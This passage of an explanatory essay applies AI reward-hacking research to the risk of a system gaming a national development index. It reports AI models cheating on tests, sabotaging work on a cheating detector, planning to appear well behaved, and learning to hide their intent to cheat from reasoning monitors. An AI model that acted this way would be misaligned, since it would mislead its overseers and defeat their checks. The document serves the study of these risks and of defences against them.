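Both studies used models that companies have since replaced, but newer ones cheat too. In June 2026 METR tried to measure how long a task, in hours of skilled human work, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. This *time horizon* was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider these figures robust. In August 2026 it reported that agents that had gone far beyond the limits of a security test seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

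The result for GPT-5.6 Sol shows that cheating can spoil a measurement even when it is detected. METR could see which attempts involved cheating and still could not say how capable the model was. UNDP would be in a weaker position if an AI had exploited a country's statistics, because it would first have to find the cheating.

### When cheating spreads

Anthropic found that cheating on coding tests can spread beyond those tests. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to those methods.

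The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained or rewarded. When researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. In about half of its answers to a simple question about its goals, its private reasoning included a plan to appear well behaved. Ordinary safety training then improved its behaviour in conversation, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it had to act.

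The researchers suspect that the model had learned to think of itself as the kind of system that does things it shouldn't. The worry for the IHDI is that a system rewarded for filling empty classrooms would also become more willing to falsify surveys or mislead inspectors. The experiment does not show that this would happen. The researchers taught the model how to cheat beforehand and chose tasks where cheating worked, and a system told only to raise the index may not regard an empty classroom as cheating.

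### What lowers the rates

Some remedies for cheating work well. When Zhong and colleagues gave models an explicit way to stop and ask a person for help, GPT-5's rate of cheating on one version of their tasks fell from 54 to 9 per cent, and o3's fell from 49 to 12 per cent. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but it also made models worse at ordinary tasks. Letting models read the tests but not edit them was a compromise between preventing cheating and preserving performance.

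The first of these would transfer most easily. A planning system that can report "no honest plan reaches this target" has an alternative to cheating, and Nepal's ministry would learn something useful from the report. UNDP's formula is public, but officials could still keep some of their checks secret, such as the date and content of a reading test for pupils.

A second approach is to have another model read the system's reasoning. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor caught 95 per cent of one model's systematic cheating when it could read the reasoning, and 60 per cent when it could see only the actions. But when they also penalised the model in training for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and often continued cheating. The monitor works best if designers do not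 train the system to satisfy it, but the temptation to do so is hard to resist once the monitor starts finding problems.

MacDiarmid and colleagues told their model during training that cheating was acceptable in these particular tasks. It still cheated nearly every time it could, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent, probably because cheating with permission does not teach a model that it breaks rules. In Nepal, this approach would do little for pupils, whose classrooms would still be empty, but it might keep the damage from spreading to the surveys.

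### Is a national index like a coding test?

The high rates of cheating come from tasks that make cheating easy. A coding test returns a result in minutes, so a system in training can make thousands of attempts and learn which tricks work. UNDP publishes the IHDI only about once a year, and some reforms take many years to affect it, so a system could not learn to game Nepal's index by trial and error there. It might learn to do so in a simulation, as the tax planner did, or it might already have the habit from training on code.

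A coding agent also usually works alone on a computer where it can reach the scorer. A national plan has to pass through ministries, courts, teachers and newspapers, and each can object. But their objections may not be a reliable safeguard, since eight of the nine World Bank staff who felt pressure to change data gave in.

Cheating is harder to identify in policy than in code. Zhong and colleagues knew that every pass was a cheat because they had made honest success impossible, but a rise in Nepal's IHDI could come from better schools, empty ones or false records. Designers could still use the same method by testing a system in a simulated country before giving it any authority. They could set a target that no honest policy could meet, such as raising adults' mean years of schooling this year when no adult is still in class. If the score rose, they would know that the system had cheated,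 and they could read its records to see how.
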